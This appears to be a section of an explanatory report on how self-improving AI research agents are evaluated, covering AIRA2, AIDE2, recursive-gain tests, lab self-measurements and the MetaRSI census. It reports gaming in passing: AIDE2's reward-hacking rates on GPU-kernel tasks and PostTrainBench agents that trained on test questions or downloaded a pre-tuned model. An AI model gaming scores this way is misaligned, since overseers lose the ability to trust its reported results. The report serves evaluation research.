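Machine learning experiments are often noisy even when nobody exploits the metric. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in agents that enter old Kaggle competitions. A bug can inflate a validation score, and a program can misread a result. If each candidate splits the data differently, a worse one may win because it drew an easier validation set.

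Toledo and colleagues found earlier that agents would win medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they chose their final submissions by test score instead of validation score. Better validation could achieve at most that gain, because the highest test scores are also partly due to luck.

AIRA₂ splits the labelled data once and uses the same split for every candidate. Agents can see 80% of the labels. The system uses another 10% to score candidates during the search, and the last 10% only to choose the final submission. A separate program calculates the scores, so an agent never reports its own result. The competition's test set influences neither the search nor the final choice, so it is an audit set.

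AIRA₂ beat an average of 81.5% of competitors across 30 competitions after 24 hours on eight graphics processors, and 83.1% after 72 hours. The best earlier system had reached 72.7%. AIRA₂ also has better tools and runs many experiments in parallel, so its evaluation method explains only part of the lead.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the overfitting reported in earlier work was evaluation noise. The small gain between 24 and 72 hours fits this conclusion, since overfitting should eventually have made the results worse. However, agents that can't see the labels also have less opportunity to overfit, so good results under this method are only indirect evidence of what went wrong in systems without it.

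### AIDE² on tasks outside the loop

AIRA₂ improves solutions to research tasks, while AIDE² rewrites the research agent that produces such solutions. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving another agent's prompts. It has a fixed budget for each task, which covers its tokens and the cost of running its code, so it can't raise its score by spending more. The agent sees a public score while it works and submits one solution, which the system scores on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average hidden score across tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, and rewrites the best one.

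Over eight days, the system produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues treat the seven acceptances as evidence of a sustained trend, but the number alone is weak evidence because the system accepts any rewrite that gets the highest grade so far. If the starting agent and all 99 rewrites were equally good and their grades differed only by chance, about four rewrites would set a new record on average, and seven or more would do so in about one run in nine. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. By the same reasoning, chance would produce about six new records in 700 attempts, so autoresearch's 20 are harder to explain as luck.

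Four benchmarks that played no part in the selection provide better evidence that AIDE² made real progress. Srikanth and colleagues used them to compare the starting agent, the best agent at step 47 and the final agent, from step 85.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Runs per task | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Programming contests | 10 | 10 | Step 85 |
| MLE-Bench | Kaggle competitions | 22 | 3 | Step 47 |
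| FML-Bench | Research code | 18 | 3 | Step 85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Weather forecasting | 1 | 3 | Step 47 |

Both evolved agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and the final one matched or beat the human-engineered agent on all four. The whole gain is therefore very unlikely to have been luck or overfitting. However, the system accepted two more rewrites after step 47, and the final agent did worse than its predecessor on two of the benchmarks. Part of the later rise in the grade may have been noise, or an improvement specific to the selection tasks.

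Weather forecasting was the least familiar task for the agents, because the loop had contained nothing like it. In all three runs, both evolved agents found the same kind of change to the forecasting model's calculations. The starting agent and the human-engineered one each found a comparable solution in at most one run. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single task.

The system also reduced reward hacking, which it had not been selecting against. Srikanth and colleagues measured this on a kind of task not used in the loop, writing fast code for graphics processors. The rate fell from 55% to 32%. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39%. A likely reason for the drop is that exploiting the public score doesn't help an agent whose grade depends on hidden data.

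### What experts and production systems reject

A good score on a research task does not guarantee good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result. Checking such work can combine tests that confirm an experiment runs with an expert's judgment of whether it answers the question.

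Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the authors may have been hard on work that took a different approach from their own. Independent experts who judged human and AI work without knowing which was which would give stronger evidence, but their reviews would be too slow for every round of a loop. At half a day per candidate, an expert would need about ten working weeks to review AIDE²'s 99 rewrites.

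A promising result can also fail in production. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the blogger bhavsarpratik, describes an autonomous research project at Anthropic that closed most of a gap on a benchmark but brought no such gain in production. People had also chosen the problem and written the marking criteria, so the benchmark success was narrower than it might seem, even without any cheating.

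Agents do cheat in this kind of work, though. The same blogger summarises PostTrainBench, in which agents had to train a language model to do better on a set of tests. Some trained it on the test questions, and others downloaded a model that someone else had already tuned. Both would have passed a quick check of the final score. To catch them, an evaluator has to know where the model and its training data came from.

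### Testing whether the improver has improved

None of these checks shows whether a system has become better at producing improvements, which would make its self-improvement recursive. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines recursive gain in a way that applies beyond robots. A new improvement procedure shows recursive gain if it produces a better system than the old procedure when both have the same starting system, experience and budget. An evaluator that neither procedure can read, train on or change must judge the results across several tasks.

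A developer could run the test as follows:

1. Save the old and new improvers.
2. Give each a copy of the same starting agent and the same records of past attempts.
3. Let both make changes until they have spent the same amount.
4. Score the two resulting agents on protected tasks.
5. Repeat the whole comparison several times.

Both improvers need to start from the same task agent. The new improver usually comes with a better one, so it could otherwise win without making a single useful change. A budget in dollars is also fairer than a fixed number of proposals, because the new improver may use many more tokens per proposal.

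The repetitions make the test expensive. If the final scores varied as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did on Polyglot (a standard deviation of 2.3 points), a developer would need about ten runs per improver for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points. At $22,000 per run, as in that system's main experiment, the twenty runs needed to compare two improvers would cost about $440,000.

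Pu and colleagues recommend a similar paired comparison and a separate calculation of total costs, including the cost of finding the new improver. If finding it cost $22,000 and it saved 10% on each later run that would otherwise cost the same amount, recovering the cost would take ten runs. Lu adds that protected tasks may differ from the work the system will do in practice, so a gain should exceed an allowance for that difference before anyone treats it as an improvement in deployment.

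The Darwin Gödel Machine comes fairly close to this test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with a variant in which the starting agent made all the modifications. The full system ended with a higher score, which suggests that better coding agents also write better modifications. But these were development scores, and the SWE-bench comparison had no repeat runs. The full system's improver also kept changing, so the result reflects the whole search rather than the ability of any one version. A more direct test would have the starting and final agents each modify fresh copies of the starting agent, then compare the results on a new benchmark.

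The evidence from AIDE² is weaker on this point. The human-engineered agent wrote all the rewrites in the main run, so that run shows that a fixed improver can build a better research agent. Srikanth and colleagues then put one of the evolved agents in charge of the outer loop. The system accepted some of its rewrites too, but they could not distinguish its performance from the human-engineered agent's. They attribute this to noise in both loops and the high cost of repeat runs. Zhou and colleagues looked for recursive gain in research on robots, where trials are slower and riskier, and found no study that demonstrated it.

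### Laboratories' measurements of their own work

AI companies have far more data on automated research than outsiders do, but the measures they publish mostly describe how much of the work AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings behind these figures.

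A biased rater could distort this number. Suppose the rater recognises 90% of the work Claude leads, but also credits Claude with 15% of the work people lead. A reported share of 26% would then mean a true share of about 15%. But the same rater would have reported at least 15% in February, even if Claude had led nothing, so a constant bias of this size can't explain the rise. The rater could still have become more generous between the two dates, or Claude's work could have begun to look more independent than it was. Anthropic could test both possibilities by having people rate a random sample from each month without seeing the model's ratings.

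OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

Neither measure shows whether research has become faster or better. An AI system could lead a quarter of the work and still leave the rate of progress unchanged, for example if people had to spend the time they saved checking its results. A measure of progress would have to compare results, such as the cost of training a model to a given standard, with what people would have achieved without the system.

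Public contests give outsiders one way to make such a comparison. METR suggests starting agents from a chosen point in a contest's history and comparing their progress with the human effort that followed. The agents may have seen the later records in their training data, so METR also suggests starting from the latest record. Ideas from published research could still give the agents an advantage that is hard to measure. Small contests also cover only part of what a laboratory does.

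### The MetaRSI census

The choice of quick checks seems to be common across the field. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, a paper that presents a system called MetaRSI, counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields. They placed each field on one of five rungs, depending on how people check its practical work:

1. Running tests or comparing answers with a key.
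2. Running a simulation.
3. Reproducing a reported result.
4. Carrying out a procedure and measuring the outcome with an instrument.
5. Having experts apply a set of criteria, with no known right answer.

Fifty-three of the 55 loops belong to fields on the first three rungs, but they may not all have used those checks. Tan and colleagues assigned the rungs according to each field's benchmark, not the verifier in the loop. One of the two exceptions, a loop that classifies criminal charges, counts as rung 5 because it belongs to law, although a classifier's answers can be compared with known labels. A coding loop would count as rung 1 even if it relied on a model's opinion.

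Another survey in the same paper gives a better estimate than the census of how often loops use automatic checks, because it classifies 45 systems by what their loops actually checked. About 69% used a target that a machine could check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The other 14 had open-ended targets, and ten of those worked in simulated games. The 69% is not directly comparable with the 96% implied by the census, because the two samples differ.

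The census is also not a random sample. Tan and colleagues added 33 of the 55 loops in August 2026, and all 33 were on the first two rungs. Without them, the count would be 20 out of 22. Many of the new loops may reflect a brief fashion for a few popular benchmarks. The census probably omits loops that companies keep private and loops that researchers abandoned for lack of a good verifier.

The first three rungs also don't necessarily provide the strongest evidence. A laboratory measurement can be better evidence than a simulation, but it takes longer and costs more, so the ranking partly reflects convenience. Tan and colleagues found that fields on higher rungs had fewer loops, even after adjusting for how well models did in 17 of the fields. This fits the earlier point that checks that are easy to run attract research, though fields with such checks may also have more programmers and public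 data.
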